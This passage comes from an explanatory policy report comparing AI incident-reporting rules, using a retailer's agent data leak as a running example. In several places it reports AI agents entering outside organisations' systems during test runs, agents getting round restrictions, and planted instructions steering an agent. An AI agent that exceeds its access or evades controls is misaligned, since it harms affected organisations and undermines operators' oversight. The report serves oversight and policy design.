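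Recommendations 4 and 8 may also conflict, since a new offence could discourage developers from reporting. The offence would be easier to prove than most existing hacking offences, because prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions without having to show intent. How serious the conflict is therefore depends largely on whether the protection for those who report covers the new offence.

### How the rules compare

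The table shows how each rule would apply to the retailer's leak.

| Rule | Start date | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Would anyone have to report the retailer's leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Formally August 2026; in practice probably December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority or the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No, because the support agent probably isn't high-risk |
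| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | August 2025 | Provider of one of the largest models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Almost certainly not |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
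| Australia's proposal | Legislation planned for 2027 | Frontier AI company, to the government | Undecided | Possibly the model firm |

### Voluntary reporting

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, make people accountable for them, and test and monitor them. It creates no duty to report, so a leak in Singapore still comes under the ordinary breach rules. In the US, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards for agent security and identity. Common standards could make incident records easier to compare, but they don't require a company to send those records to anyone.

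The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has come closer to a common report. Its 2025 reporting framework for AI incidents has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, quoted in the European Commission's draft, includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, whether or not they are serious, so the retailer's leak would probably qualify. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could have caused harm. The OECD's definitions are the broadest discussed here, but companies have no duty to report under them.

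Public databases are less useful for leaks. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Medicare case, but only because the incident became public. If a company privately tells its regulator and 900 customers about a leak, the leak may never appear in a public database. RAND found that misinformation and deepfakes made up a large share of public incidents, but that share may reflect journalists' attention more than agents' behavior.

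Developers' own disclosures contain more detail. Anthropic's July review reported how many test runs it covered and how many intrusions it found, so readers could judge how rare the intrusions were. But a developer that never reviews its logs has nothing to disclose, and one that does still decides what to search for and when to publish.

#### Demands under a general power

A regulator can also demand incident records without an AI-specific law. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It was using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

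An agency's demand for information can uncover incidents that no reporting rule covers, including leaks without personal data. But the agency needs a reason to investigate before it asks, so the demand comes late. If an organisation's key leaks in July, for example, a subpoena in October is too late to help it.

### Whether agents need their own reporting rules

#### The case for relying on existing law

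The best evidence for technology-neutral rules is that they have already worked. Under ordinary breach law, Singapore's regulator learned of Bee Cheng Hiang's faulty mailing within two days, and Spain's learned of an attack carried out through an agent. Neither affected organisation needed a special rule to recognise that it had a breach. Rules written for AI would also require regulators to define "agent", and companies would then argue about whether a person had approved enough steps to take their software outside the definition.

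Extra reports also have drawbacks. Hickman, the lawyer quoted by White & Case, expects a single EU reporting portal to have limited impact, because some of the parallel duties would remain outside it. Hickman also warns that a company that files a notice risks enforcement by regulators in several member states over the same facts. According to a post in the newsletter geomastery, Australia's Home Affairs department concedes in a review of its cybersecurity strategy that compliance reporting takes scarce staff away from incident response.

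Regulators have limited staff too, and receiving more incident reports won't make anyone safer if they can't analyse them. After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society asked who would investigate serious AI incidents and how the public would know that the investigators were capable of it, according to Information Age.

#### The case for agent-specific reports

Supporters of new rules can reply that the Singaporean and Spanish cases reached regulators because they involved personal data. The Medicare intrusion and a leaked machine key that nobody used would go unreported under privacy law. Even when a company reports a breach, the regulator's form may not show that an agent was responsible.

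Near misses are even harder to see. Tsipursky argues in *AI near misses* that AI should have the kind of near-miss reporting that Australia already uses in aviation, healthcare and workplace safety. In the US aviation system, for example, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other staff since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports within ten days. This gives people a good reason to report their own mistakes, and others can learn from them before similar ones cause a crash.

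Aviation is a useful but imperfect comparison, because a pilot usually knows about a near miss, whereas a company may not notice that its agent almost sent a file to the wrong person. Near-miss reporting for agents therefore depends on good monitoring, and companies with poor monitoring would report the fewest near misses.

There is also a security argument for incident reporting. *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), a submission to a government consultation by the Australian charity Good Ancestors, links reporting to ministers' powers to direct critical infrastructure companies. A minister can hardly use those powers against a threat that nobody has reported.

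#### How many reports there would be

Much of the disagreement depends on what would trigger a report. OpenAI said it had searched billions of runs for incidents. If only one run in a million showed any misaligned behaviour, and companies had to report each one, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Many would probably describe an agent that ignored a formatting instruction. The critics are right that such a duty would overwhelm regulators.

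A narrower trigger would produce far fewer reports. If Anthropic had been required to file a report for each organisation whose systems its models entered, its July review would have led to three reports. Spain's regulator alone receives hundreds of breach notices a month, so three more, each about an outside party's AI agent inside a real system, would not have overwhelmed it.

The evidence seems to favour different solutions for leaks and intrusions. Regulators already receive notices of personal data leaks, and adding a question about AI to the existing form would give them most of the information they lack. The victim of an intrusion may not know about it, and under every AI rule described here, the report goes to an authority. A short rule requiring operators to warn the organisation their agent entered would help victims more than another report to a regulator. The main objection is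 that such a rule would punish honest operators without affecting criminals, so it would work best with some protection for operators who give prompt warnings.

Near misses are harder to write reporting rules for. A voluntary, confidential reporting scheme would be a sensible start, because nobody yet knows how many near misses there are or which ones are worth reading about.

### What an agent report would add to a breach form

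Breach forms already include questions about the people affected, the data and the company's response. The next table lists questions that a supplement for agents could add, with the answers the retailer could give at 18:00 on Monday.

| Extra item | Why it would help | The retailer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, its model and their versions | Other organisations may use the same version | A support agent on the vendor's platform; the vendor is confirming the versions |
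| Whether the agent was doing real work or was in a test | Tests may run with weaker safeguards | Real work |
| What the agent had permission to do, and whether it got round a restriction | A permission that is too broad needs a different repair from an agent that evades controls | It could attach customer files without approval; the retailer is checking for evasion |
| Whether the cause was a mistake or a planted instruction | An attacker may send the same instruction to other companies | Unknown |
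| Any credential exposed, even without personal data | Its issuer may need to look for misuse | One database key, revoked at 10:00 on Monday |
| Outside systems the agent entered, and when their owners heard | The owners may not have noticed | The retailer is checking the trace |
| When the agent acted, when an alert fired and when a person read it | Long gaps show that monitoring isn't working | 02:10 and 02:14 on Friday; 09:30 on Monday |
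| Whether other customers' agents could do the same | A fault in a shared platform can cause many leaks | Only the vendor can answer |

A near-miss report would also need to record what stopped the agent, such as a blocked attachment or an employee who noticed the wrong file in time.

The supplement would add little work for the retailer, which needs most of these facts for its breach notice anyway. The last item is different because the vendor has no duty under the GDPR to tell the regulator about a fault in its platform, and the retailer can't see other customers' agents. The regulator would have to ask the vendor, and it would know to do so only if the retailer named the vendor in its report.
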